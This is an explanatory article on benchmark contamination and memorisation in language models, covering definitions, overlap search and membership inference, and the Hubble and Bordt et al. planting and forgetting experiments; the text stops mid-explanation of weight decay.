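# Benchmark contamination and memorisation in language models: how they differ and how each can hide the other

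## What contamination and memorisation are, and what a score can say about them

Benchmark contamination and memorisation are two related problems in measuring what large language models can do. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text called its training data. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) as well as it can. Researchers then test the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers and an agreed way of marking. GSM8K, for example, is a well-known benchmark of school-level mathematics word problems. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model answers correctly.

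A benchmark is contaminated when its test questions, or close versions of them, were in a model's training data. A model has memorised a piece of training text when it has stored that text and can draw on it later. The two often occur together, and people often infer one from signs of the other. But a question in the training data may have no lasting effect on the model, and a model may use other text it memorised to answer a question that was not in its training data.

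A benchmark's questions are a sample of a larger set of similar problems. Their answers are already known, so a model's score is useful as an estimate of how it would do on the problems outside the benchmark. For that estimate to hold, the model must not have seen the questions before the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Only the first student's score helps predict how that student will do on the next exam.

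Researchers used to keep training and test data separate by splitting one dataset in two and training on one part only. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models*, point out that web-scale training data has made a clean split very difficult. Researchers build many benchmarks from web text and then publish them on the web.

### How test questions get into training data

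Developers gather much of their training text automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists public internet text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and describes a crawler that collects pages from public websites. A crawler can collect pages that contain exam questions along with other pages. Benchmark questions can also enter the training data without the original benchmark file. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks spread quickly to code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, and even an access-restricted benchmark can enter training data indirectly, for instance when developers train a model on another model's outputs.

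Sometimes a benchmark's material was in circulation before the benchmark existed. MMMU-Pro, for example, was built from university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. In April 2026 Anthropic found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in the training data of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Most had come through textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls. Anthropic could not determine how this had affected the score and left the benchmark out of its report.

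Developers try to filter such material out, but some gets through. Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, targeted questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition also used as a benchmark. After filtering, Anthropic found reworded questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data.

### What the two words mean

Contamination means that benchmark questions appear in a model's training data. Establishing it requires the benchmark and the training data, but not the model itself. A model is exposed to a particular question if it trained on that question. If 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions were in the training data, the benchmark is 30% contaminated for that model, regardless of what the model learned from them.

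It is hard to say exactly what counts as contamination. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, ask whether part of a question should count, how large that part must be, and whether a single verbatim appearance among 1.4 trillion tokens gives a model any unfair advantage. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) counts any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test question. This includes paraphrases and alternative correct answers, but generally excludes test questions that appear without their answers. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets the system reach its score through something other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

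If the definition of contamination included its effect on the score, nobody could call a question contaminated before measuring that effect, which is usually unknown. Defining contamination by presence alone separates what an auditor can look up from what takes an experiment. It also gives a rule for cases in which the training data contains the questions' source material. Angulo and colleagues would ask whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. If a benchmark's authors wrote their questions from published medical case reports, and only the reports are in the training data, secrecy would not have prevented it. The questions themselves never leaked, although the model may well answer some of them from memory.

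Memorisation is a fact about a trained model, and its cleanest definition compares that model with one that usually nobody has built. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a text x as

memorisation of x = (average performance on x after training with x) − (average performance on x after training without x)

where the averages run over many models, each trained on a random selection of the data. They put this into practice by training 400 small models on each of three text collections and giving every model a random quarter of the documents. For any one document, then, roughly 100 models had trained on it and 300 had not. Performance was the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly. One announcement in capital letters came out at about 0.65: models that had trained on it predicted 65 percentage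 points more of its tokens. Stock-market notices written from a template came out at about 0.04, because a model that missed one such notice had still trained on its near-copies.

Benchmark questions can raise the same problem as the stock-market notices. If fifty websites reprint a test question, its duplicate count (the number of times it appears in the training data) is fifty. Removing one copy changes almost nothing, so by the formula the model has hardly memorised the question. To be relevant to a benchmark score, the comparison has to leave out every copy of the question and every reworded version.

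The comparison also takes too much compute for large models, because it requires training hundreds of them to examine one. *TRAP* (2026) describes a version that uses only two models, trained with the same recipe on different halves of the data, so that each serves as the comparison for the other's half. The estimate is correct on average but noisy for any single text.

Most research therefore uses a narrower definition that needs only the model being studied. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable if the model produces it exactly when given the words that preceded it in the training data and always choosing the most likely next token. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the prompt "My phone number is" yields "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

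This definition misses much of what a model has memorised. With 50 tokens of context, Carlini and colleagues got a model of 6 billion parameters to complete 33% of the passages in a sample weighted towards often-repeated text. With 450 tokens, the same model completed 65%. The definition also misses text because it requires the model to take the most likely token every time. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, fails to complete under that rule but reproduces exactly about one time in seven when the program picks at random among the likely tokens. In partial memorisation, the model retains too little of a text to reproduce it, but what it retains can still change which of four options it picks in a multiple-choice test.

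The definition can also include text that the model never stored, since some continuations are easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. It produced the next ten tokens about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages inside it. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat extraction as evidence of memorisation only where the model does better on a text than on comparable text that it cannot have seen. This requirement brings the narrow definition closer to the counterfactual one, but uses similar texts in place of a model trained without the text.

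### From exposure to a higher score

A contaminated question can raise a score only if the model trained on it (exposure), retained something of the question or its answer (storage), and used what it retained during the test. A copy on the web is not enough for exposure, since the crawler may have missed it or a filter may have removed it. The model may not use what it stored if the test words the question differently or if it works the problem out afresh. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, found that models can memorise test answers without benefiting from them.

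Finally, the question must be one that the model would otherwise have missed. A strong model that recites the solution to an easy problem doesn't raise its score, because it would have answered correctly anyway. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, makes the related point that even word-for-word reproduction does not show whether a correct answer came from ability or from prior access.

Take a benchmark of 100 questions and a model whose clean score, the score it would have had without exposure, is 60%. Thirty of the questions were in its training data. It stored 10 of those and uses them during the test, so it gets all 10 right. It would have got 6 of the 10 right anyway. Exposure therefore adds 4 correct answers, and the observed score is 64%. Inflation is the observed score minus the clean score, here 4 points. So contamination is 30%, memorisation 10% and inflation 4%, all for the same model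 on the same test. As a formula:

inflation = (share of questions seen) × (share of those stored and used) × (chance of otherwise being wrong)

= 30% × 1/3 × 40% = 4 points

Contamination alone determines only the maximum inflation. If the model had stored and used all 30 questions, inflation would have been 12 points, and if it had stored none, zero. The same 4 points could come from a benchmark with 10% contamination that the model stored completely, or from one with 100% contamination of which it stored a tenth. Inflation also depends on the model's ability. With the same 10 questions stored, a model with a clean score of 20% gains 8 points and a model with a clean score of 95% gains half a point, which makes weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

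The formula assumes that the stored questions are of average difficulty, which may not be true. Widely circulated questions may be easy classics, or they may be well known because people find them hard. If the model would have got 9 of its 10 stored questions right anyway, inflation falls to 1 point; if only 2, it rises to 8. The formula also assumes that a stored answer is always correct and that exposure doesn't affect the model's answers to other questions. The last assumption is doubtful. In experiments with GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* found that training on similar material without the test questions often helped as much as training on the test questions themselves, so some of the apparent benefit of exposure may come from practice on similar material.

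BrowseComp is a benchmark of obscure facts that a model has to find on the open web, and some of its answers have leaked online. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on it with no web access and no room to reason first, and it answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those transcripts were long and showed real deduction, so Anthropic also looked at the short ones alone, where 15.1% were right, and considered that figure the better upper limit on memorisation. With its tools, the model scored 86.9%. How much memorisation inflated that score depends on which answers the model had stored, as well as how many. If it had stored and used 15.1% of the answers, and those questions were of average difficulty, the formula gives a clean score of about 84.6% and an inflation of about 2.3 points. If the stored answers all belonged to questions on which its searches would have failed, inflation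 would be the full 15.1 points.

### Seen or unseen, memorised or not

Exposure and memorisation can combine in four ways, and everyday questions supply an example of each.

| | Answer memorised | Answer not memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Question seen | A riddle that dozens of quiz sites reprint with its solution | A homework question that one student once posted on a small forum |
| Question unseen | The chemical symbol for tungsten, which the model learned from ordinary chemistry pages | A puzzle that a teacher made up last week |

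Claude Opus 4.5 gave an example of a question both seen and memorised. An AIME problem asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator of the reduced fraction. In the transcript that Anthropic published, the model correctly counted 27,904 suitable sets out of 32,768. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which the count had already excluded, and wrote that 27,903/32,768 was in lowest terms. Those two numbers add up to 60,671, but the model answered 237, which is correct. Together with the AIME material in the training data, this jump is good evidence that the model had seen the answer, stored it and used it. It is weaker evidence that memorisation inflated the score, because the model made only one mistake in its working and might have solved the problem unaided on another attempt.

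CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, seems to be a case where a model was trained on the questions but did not memorise them, or at least did not score higher because of it. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs in the training data of Claude Mythos Preview. It then rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking about the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that relied on memorised answers should have done worse on the new versions, but Mythos Preview did slightly better, as did two competitors' models. A hundred items cannot rule out a small effect, and the rewritten ones may have been a little easier. The model could also have memorised some of the pairs without using them, since the test only compared scores.

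The tungsten question draws on legitimate memory. The model has stored a periodic table and many chemistry pages, none of which contains the test question. Knowledge tests are meant to measure whether a model has retained such facts, so *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* does not count the world knowledge that closed-book questions require as contamination. How legitimate such memory is depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a task that asks a model to predict, from historical evidence, which gene causes a disease. If the discovery was made before the end of the model's training, the model can recall it, and the score then has little to do with prediction even if the model has never seen the question.

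The surest way to test a model on questions it has neither seen nor memorised is to use questions published after its training data ends. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March, after the training cutoff of Claude Mythos Preview, so the model's 97.6% on the six problems cannot come from exposure to them.

Finding test questions in the training data doesn't prove that the model memorised them and that its score is too high. On CharXiv, that conclusion would probably have been wrong. A score can also be inflated when a search finds no matches, because string matching misses what Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call semantic duplicates, which are training items that match a test question in content but not in wording (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*).

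Evidence about a model can be similarly misleading about its training data. A model that completes a test question word for word may have trained on the textbook the question came from rather than on the benchmark, or the wording may be easy to guess. The model may also have trained on questions it cannot complete. Cooper and colleagues stress that failure to extract a text is not evidence that the text was absent from the training data.

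### How researchers look for each

Overlap search looks for contamination directly. It needs the training data and usually works by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The program cuts each test question into overlapping runs of, for example, 13 words and looks up each run in the training data. Tools such as *Infini-gram mini* (2025) index tens of terabytes of text for these searches. The analyst must decide how long a run should be and how many runs must match before a question counts as seen. Searching for short runs flags stock phrases unrelated to the benchmark, but searching for long ones misses copies with a few changed words. Singh and colleagues list one developer that flagged a question on a single match, another that required more than 70% of its runs to match, and a third that tolerated small mismatches within a run. Developers also use overlap search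 to filter data before training. For long test items, Anthropic dropped any document that shared more than 40% of its 20-token runs with a benchmark.

A completion test checks for memorisation and requires access only to the model. The tester gives the model the start of a test question and checks whether it produces the rest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from a GSM8K question containing the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If the model completes "Jerica is" with exactly "twice Louis' age.", it very likely trained on the question. A long, peculiar continuation is stronger evidence than a short or formulaic one. Testers can check how much guessing contributes by running the same test on text the model cannot have seen, such as questions from the same benchmark that were held out of training.

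Membership inference sits between the two because it tries to infer the training data from the model's behaviour. The tester looks at the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of a test question and guesses from them whether the question was in the training data. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) summarises the approach as using likelihoods, losses (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) and statistics on single tokens. One variant concentrates on a question's least probable tokens, since a model should give unusual words a higher probability if it has seen them in the same place before. Another, which *Excess Separability* (2026) describes, compares the probability of a whole benchmark's questions in their published order with that of the same questions shuffled. A higher probability for the published order is a sign that the model trained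 on the file. Single questions are harder to judge, because a plain, predictable question gets a high probability whether or not the model trained on it, and a question that the model saw but did not memorise leaves no signal.

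## Hubble: test questions planted in one of two otherwise identical models

Finding a test question in a finished model's training data does not show how the model would have answered without it. To learn that, researchers have to control the training themselves. Magar and Schwartz did this in 2022 with BERT, an older and much smaller type of language model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

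Magar and Schwartz used simple classification tasks. In one of them, SST-5, the model rates a sentence from a film review on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They drew two random groups of 1,000 test sentences. They mixed many copies of the first group, each sentence followed by its correct label, into text from Wikipedia and trained BERT on the mixture. Then they trained the model further on SST-5's ordinary training examples, as was usual with BERT, and tested it on both groups.

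Magar and Schwartz measured memorisation before the second round of training, as how much more often the model filled in the right label for seen sentences than for unseen ones. They measured benefit afterwards, as the difference in the model's accuracy between the two groups. With 200 copies in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia text, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and the benefit almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points and the benefit less than 1. That model had stored some of the labels but did practically no better at the task on the sentences it had seen.

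The benefit could also exceed the measured memorisation. This happened when the copies appeared only in the first third of training, where the benefit was as high as 17 points. The fill-in test had evidently missed part of what the model stored, so Magar and Schwartz treat its result as a lower limit on memorisation.

These numbers don't carry over to current models. BERT is trained to predict only the 15% of tokens that are hidden from it, so over 100 copies of a sentence it is trained on the label about 15 times, while a model that predicts the next token is trained on it in every copy. The models were also weak, with at most 37% accuracy on unseen SST-5 sentences, compared with 45% for the standard release of BERT. The experiment compared two groups of sentences in the same model, so it could not show whether the planted sentences had changed the model's answers on the others.

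### How the pairs were built

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models of the current type and added a second model for comparison. Its open models were released in October 2025, and the main ones come in pairs. The "standard" model in each pair trained on filtered web text. The "perturbed" model trained on the same text in nearly the same order, with book excerpts, biographies, chats, and test questions with their answers inserted between documents. The four pairs have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The planted passages total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller body of text and 0.016% of the larger one. The perturbed models did as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

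Most of the planted test questions came from five established benchmarks:

- PopQA asks for facts, and the model writes the answer itself.
- MMLU has exam questions from 57 subjects, with four options each.
- HellaSwag asks which of four continuations of a text makes sense.
- PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work.
- WinoGrande asks which of two things a word in a sentence refers to.

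A slide from the same team (Jia, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2026) shows a planted PopQA item, the question of who wrote *Holiday* with its answer, Philip Barry.

Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. About half the material received none and served as held-out questions. The copy counts would be wrong if the web text also contained the questions, so Wei, Godbole and colleagues removed web documents that matched the longer planted passages. Short test questions would have matched too many documents, so the researchers instead dropped any question that already appeared word for word in the web text. Reworded versions may have remained, but both models of a pair would have trained on them.

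### Why the random draw matters

Questions with many copies on the web may be shorter, more famous or easier than questions with few. If a model does better on questions that appear fifty times in its training data, an auditor cannot tell whether the copies helped or people copy easy questions more often. Hubble set the number of copies for each question at random, so groups with different numbers of copies are about equally hard on average. A clear difference in accuracy between them must come from the copies.

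The standard model gives the clean score, which audits of existing models have to estimate. The inflation is the perturbed model's score on the planted questions minus the standard model's score on the same questions. The same subtraction on held-out questions shows whether training on some of a benchmark's questions changed the score on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues' measure of counterfactual memorisation averages over hundreds of models and can be computed for a single text. Hubble has only one pair of models for each size and amount of training text, so it averages over questions instead. It can show how 16 copies affect results on a group of PopQA questions, but provides little evidence about any one of them. Two training runs also never produce quite the same model, and the models in a pair sometimes disagree on questions that neither trained on, so a gap of one or two points between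 their scores may be due to chance.

### What the copies did to the scores

Among the models trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei, Godbole and colleagues found higher accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA questions with just one planted copy. The item about *Holiday* is about fifteen tokens long, roughly one part in seven billion of that training text. In the 2026 version of the paper, they say a little more cautiously that memorisation begins at one copy "for some test sets".

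In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) later measured the gains for the largest pair of models, which have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions, 30% of which had planted copies, and measured how far the contaminated score was from the standard model's score on the same questions. Both scores used the standard model's answers to the held-out questions, so only the planted questions could cause an error. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

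| Benchmark | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 2.4 | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| MMLU | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| WinoGrande | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Dividing by 0.3 gives the approximate gain on the planted questions alone. On PopQA, this gain is 8 points for one copy, 39 points for 16 copies and 80 points for 64 or more. On MMLU, it is about 44 points for 64 or more copies. The standard model scores about 54% on MMLU, so the perturbed model must have answered nearly all of the heavily copied questions correctly.

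The figures for one copy are upper limits because they are root-mean-square errors, which count chance differences in either direction. If two models disagreed at random on one planted question in seven, the error would be about 0.9 points even without any memorisation. So a single copy of a HellaSwag or PIQA question may not have raised the score at all in this pair, although it did in the models trained on a fifth as much text, where each copy was less diluted.

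The study also confirms that inflation depends on which questions leak. Wei, Li and colleagues took the heavily copied MMLU questions, which the contaminated model had trained on at least 64 times each, and sorted them into easy, medium and hard by how confident the standard model was in the right answer. They again made leaked questions 30% of the test, using each group in turn. The error was 0.5 points with easy questions, 10.3 with medium ones and 29.2 with hard ones, nearly all of the 30 points possible.

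Hubble's perturbed models improved little or not at all on held-out questions, so most of the inflation in their scores comes from recall of particular questions. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found small improvements on PopQA and under some ways of scoring HellaSwag. Under other ways of scoring HellaSwag, and on WinoGrande, the perturbed models did slightly worse than the standard ones. The researchers suggest that a handful of test questions in pretraining is too little to teach a model the task. In the GPT-2 Large experiments in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, by contrast, training on similar material often helped as much as training on the test questions themselves.

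ELLie, a smaller benchmark that tests whether a model understands sentences with words left out, seemed to show the opposite. The standard models got almost none of its questions right, while the perturbed models got more than half of the held-out ones right. This happened because many ELLie items share their first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, so the random draw had put near-copies of the held-out items into the training data. A check for duplicates had not caught them. Wei, Godbole and colleagues concluded that ELLie could not be used to study how copies lose their effect in a larger body of text.

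### When memory makes answers worse

WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or so and have opposite answers. In a well-known example of this type, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big. In the other version, "it" is too small, so the word refers to the suitcase. Hubble's training data contained at most one sentence from each pair. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that the perturbed models did worse on the other sentence than on questions that had no planted partner. Most of the wording was the same, so the models probably favoured the answer they had memorised, which was now wrong.

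Changing the question format did similar damage. Some WinoGrande questions went into the training data as complete sentences with the correct word filled in, and others as multiple-choice questions with a gap in the sentence, two options and the correct answer. The perturbed models did well when tested in the planted format, but in the other format they did worse on planted questions than on unseen ones. For questions planted as multiple choice and tested as complete sentences, accuracy even fell as the number of copies rose. The correct answer was the same in both formats, so it is less clear why memorisation lowered accuracy here.

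This matters for a common way of checking benchmark scores. Researchers change the questions slightly, test the model again and treat any drop as the part of the score that came from memorisation. But the drop has two components:

drop = (score on original questions − clean score) + (clean score − score on altered questions)

Only the first component is inflation. The second is zero if the altered questions are as hard as the originals and memory of the originals doesn't affect answers to the altered ones. Suppose a model would score 70% on either version without exposure. After exposure it scores 85% on the originals but 62% on the altered questions, because it confuses them with the originals. The drop between versions is 23 points, but exposure raised the score on the originals by 15. In this case a large drop is still good evidence of memorisation, but it overstates how much memorisation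 raised the score.

The same reasoning makes the absence of a drop more informative. When Anthropic rewrote 100 CharXiv items so that their answers changed, Claude Mythos Preview scored slightly higher on the new versions. If it had confused them with the originals, its score should have fallen by more than the original score was inflated. This would not apply if memory helped with both versions, for instance because the model had stored a description of the chart.

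### Reworded copies in the training data

Wei, Godbole and colleagues also changed the wording in the training data. They trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, replacing the exact copies of MMLU questions with paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. A question that the draw had assigned 64 copies now appeared in 64 different wordings. Both models scored no better than random guessing on the original wording, even though paraphrases of many of the questions had appeared dozens of times in their training data.

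Paraphrases may not be harmless. The standard model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, scored 28.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model that barely beats guessing may also be unable to connect a reworded question with the original. When trained on 500 billion tokens, the standard model scored 53.9%, but the paraphrase experiment did not include models trained on that much text.

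The same two models did learn facts from paraphrased biographies of invented people, which were also in their training data. When the larger model had to choose a missing detail and could see the rest of the biography, it was right 89% of the time, against 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When it was given only the person's name, it did better than the exact-copy model at high copy counts. MMLU may have been harder because the model must answer with only the letter of an option, which has no connection with the content of the question.

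### How many copies a detector needs

Because the copy counts are known, researchers can also use Hubble to measure how well membership inference works. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen planted question a higher score than a randomly chosen held-out one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

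The table shows AUROCs for MMLU questions in models trained on 500 billion tokens. The detector, Min-K%++, scores a text by its least probable tokens, after adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each point. It was generally the best of the four detectors that Wei, Godbole and colleagues tried. The last row is a control. The standard model trained on none of these questions, so the detector should do no better than chance there.

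| Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, perturbed | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.986 |
| 1 billion parameters, perturbed | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.681 | 0.887 | 0.996 |
| 8 billion parameters, standard | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.450 |

For questions planted once, the detector ranks 42 of 100 pairs wrongly in the larger model and 48 in the smaller one. At 16 copies, it works well on the larger model and poorly on the smaller one. Across all planted questions, the AUROC for the larger model is 0.743, which mainly reflects how many questions had few copies. So a detector that looks useful on average can be almost useless for questions that leaked once.

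Memorised test questions can raise a score with far fewer copies than detectors need to identify them reliably. Wei, Li and colleagues measured both effects in the pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. For PopQA questions with 16 copies, accuracy rose by about 39 points, but the detector Min-K%++ had an AUROC of 0.724, so it still misranked more than a quarter of the pairings of a planted question with an unplanted one. With one copy, accuracy rose by at most 8 points and the AUROC was 0.551. A better detector would not have helped much, since even comparing each question's probability in the perturbed and standard models, which no outside auditor could do, gave an AUROC of only 0.560 for one copy.

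Partial memorisation can raise a model's score without being detected. To get a question right, a model only has to rate the correct answer above the wrong ones. Suppose it would give the correct one of two options a 48% chance and the wrong one 52%. If slight memorisation of the planted text changes these to 51% and 49%, the model now answers correctly, but the probability of the text as a whole hardly changes. A detector has to distinguish that tiny change from much larger differences between questions, some of which are more predictable than others.

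The accuracy gain is also an average over many questions, while the AUROC concerns one pair at a time. An auditor who only wants to know whether a benchmark leaked can also average over many questions. With 1,000 planted and 1,000 held-out questions, chance typically moves an AUROC by about 0.013, so a value of 0.55 would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the planted set, but still very weak evidence about any particular question. The auditor would also need held-out questions from the same source, which most benchmarks do not have.

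AUROCs from different studies are hard to compare. For MMLU questions with 16 copies in this same model, Min-K%++ reached 0.943 in the original Hubble paper and 0.789 in the later study. The dependence on copy count is much better established than any single AUROC, since both studies found weak detection at one copy and nearly perfect detection at 64 or more.

### Model size and the form of the test

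Hubble's largest models are small by current standards. Wei, Godbole and colleagues compare the 500 billion tokens used to train them with the 15 trillion used for Meta's Llama 3. At the same copy count, the model with 8 billion parameters memorised more than the one with 1 billion, so a much larger model might memorise a question from a single copy. But the same number of copies had less effect in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion, and large models are trained on far more text. Hubble's results alone don't show which effect would be stronger in those models.

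The planted copies were also unusually clean. Each was a separate document containing only the question and the correct answer, and it was never split. On the web, a question may appear in the middle of a long page, with its answer missing, wrong or several paragraphs away.

On four of the five established benchmarks, all but PopQA, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer option and counted the most probable one as its choice. This scoring can detect memories too weak for the model to produce the answer unaided. It also limits how much scores can inflate. The standard model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, already gets about 80% of PIQA questions right, so even perfect recall could add only about 20 points. On MUNCH, a test of metaphors that Hubble also included, the standard models scored above 96%, which left almost no room for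 a gain. On PopQA, the models had to write their answers and had no options to guess from, which is probably one reason its scores rose the most.

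## Test questions repeated up to 144 times and then forgotten

Hubble's planted questions had less effect in 500 billion tokens of training text than in 100 billion. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that such effects can disappear under some conditions, so that a model that has trained on a question 144 times does no better on it than on questions it has never seen.

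### Training far beyond the Chinchilla ratio

The effect of a leaked question depends on how much text a model trains on relative to its size. The usual measure comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which researchers trained over 400 models to find the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the same amount can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. The researchers found that a model with twice the parameters should train on twice the tokens. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Bordt and colleagues use this ratio as a unit, so for a model with 124 million parameters, one Chinchilla is about 2.5 billion tokens.

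The ratio minimises only the cost of training, not the cost of using the model afterwards. Developers often go far beyond it on purpose because a small model trained for longer is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B in its dataset *training tokens per parameter*. These are about 11 and 28 Chinchillas.

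### How the questions went into the training data

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Four of them, HellaSwag, PIQA, MMLU and WinoGrande, were also in Hubble. The others were ARC-Easy (school science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Social IQa (everyday social situations). They held out 10,000 questions and divided the rest into groups, which they added to the training data 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. Every group had the same mixture of benchmarks. They inserted each copy of a question, with its correct answer, as a separate document at a random position.

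Near-duplicates could have spoiled the comparison, as they did for ELLie in Hubble. PIQA, for instance, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, one with the answer "push the door shut" and the other with "shut the door". Bordt and colleagues therefore removed similar questions, including 7,386 of PIQA's 16,113. To check the result, they compared a model that scored over 97% on its planted questions with a model that had trained on none. On the held-out questions, the two scored 42.2% and 41.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The held-out score is therefore a good estimate of the clean score, although it comes from different questions.

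### More copies, larger models, more text

The table shows accuracy in percent for models that trained on exactly one Chinchilla.

| Parameters | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of each question raised the 774-million-parameter model's score by almost 16 points. Without exposure, the model would have missed about 51% of the questions, so by the formula for inflation it stored and used the answers to about 31% of all the questions. The same calculation gives 10% for the smallest model. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could raise the 774-million-parameter model's score by as much as 3 points, even though one copy each of 10,000 questions makes up about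 0.003% of its training text. They left single copies out of the main experiments because in early trials the effect was often only one or two points, too small to measure reliably.

The gain shrank with longer training. In the smallest model, 12 copies of each question added 18 points at two Chinchillas. At 15 Chinchillas, the model did no better on those questions than on the held-out ones, within the margin of error. All 12 copies were still in the training data, so an overlap search would have flagged all of these questions as contaminated.

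### What happens when the copies stop

In that experiment the copies were spread throughout training. To see whether their effect lasts, Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model again and inserted all the copies between the first and second Chinchilla. Right afterwards, the model predicted the planted questions much better than the held-out ones. After one further Chinchilla of clean text, this advantage was much smaller, but accuracy was still inflated for every group. After five further Chinchillas, about 12 billion tokens, the accuracy gain had disappeared even for questions with 144 copies.

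The later text had to be new for the model to forget the planted questions completely. When the researchers trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the second Chinchilla, its advantage on those questions levelled off above zero. This may explain why some earlier studies, which often trained on one dataset many times, found that models never fully forget certain examples.

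Bordt and colleagues then tested larger models by continuing the training of OLMo, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). They inserted four whole benchmarks into the training data, four times each. This raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain was gone. WinoGrande and ARC-Easy scores no longer differed significantly from those before contamination, while HellaSwag and PIQA scores were still about 2 points too high. The researchers stopped there, so they did not measure how much of the gain would have remained at the end of training.

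The version with 1 billion parameters lost 96% of a 15-point gain in 1% of its remaining training. The larger model has 5.9 times as many parameters, and the two forgetting curves nearly coincide if it gets 5.9 times as many tokens. On this evidence, the number of training tokens a model needs to forget test questions grows in proportion to its size, so it makes sense to measure forgetting time in Chinchillas. But two models are weak evidence for such a rule, especially for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

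### How new text removes old text

Each training step slightly changes the model's parameters so that it predicts the current batch of text better. If the batch contains a test question, the model assigns that question a higher probability afterwards. Later batches change the same parameters to fit other text, and nothing restores the earlier change unless the question appears again.

A second process, weight decay, shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. Developers use it to keep training stable and to help models do well on new text. In AdamW, a widely used training method, each step is

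new parameters = (1 − learning rate × weight decay) × old parameters − learning rate × update from the current batch

The final parameters are thus a weighted sum of the starting values and all updates, with less weight on older ones. If the learning rate is constant, the fraction of an update that survives T further steps is

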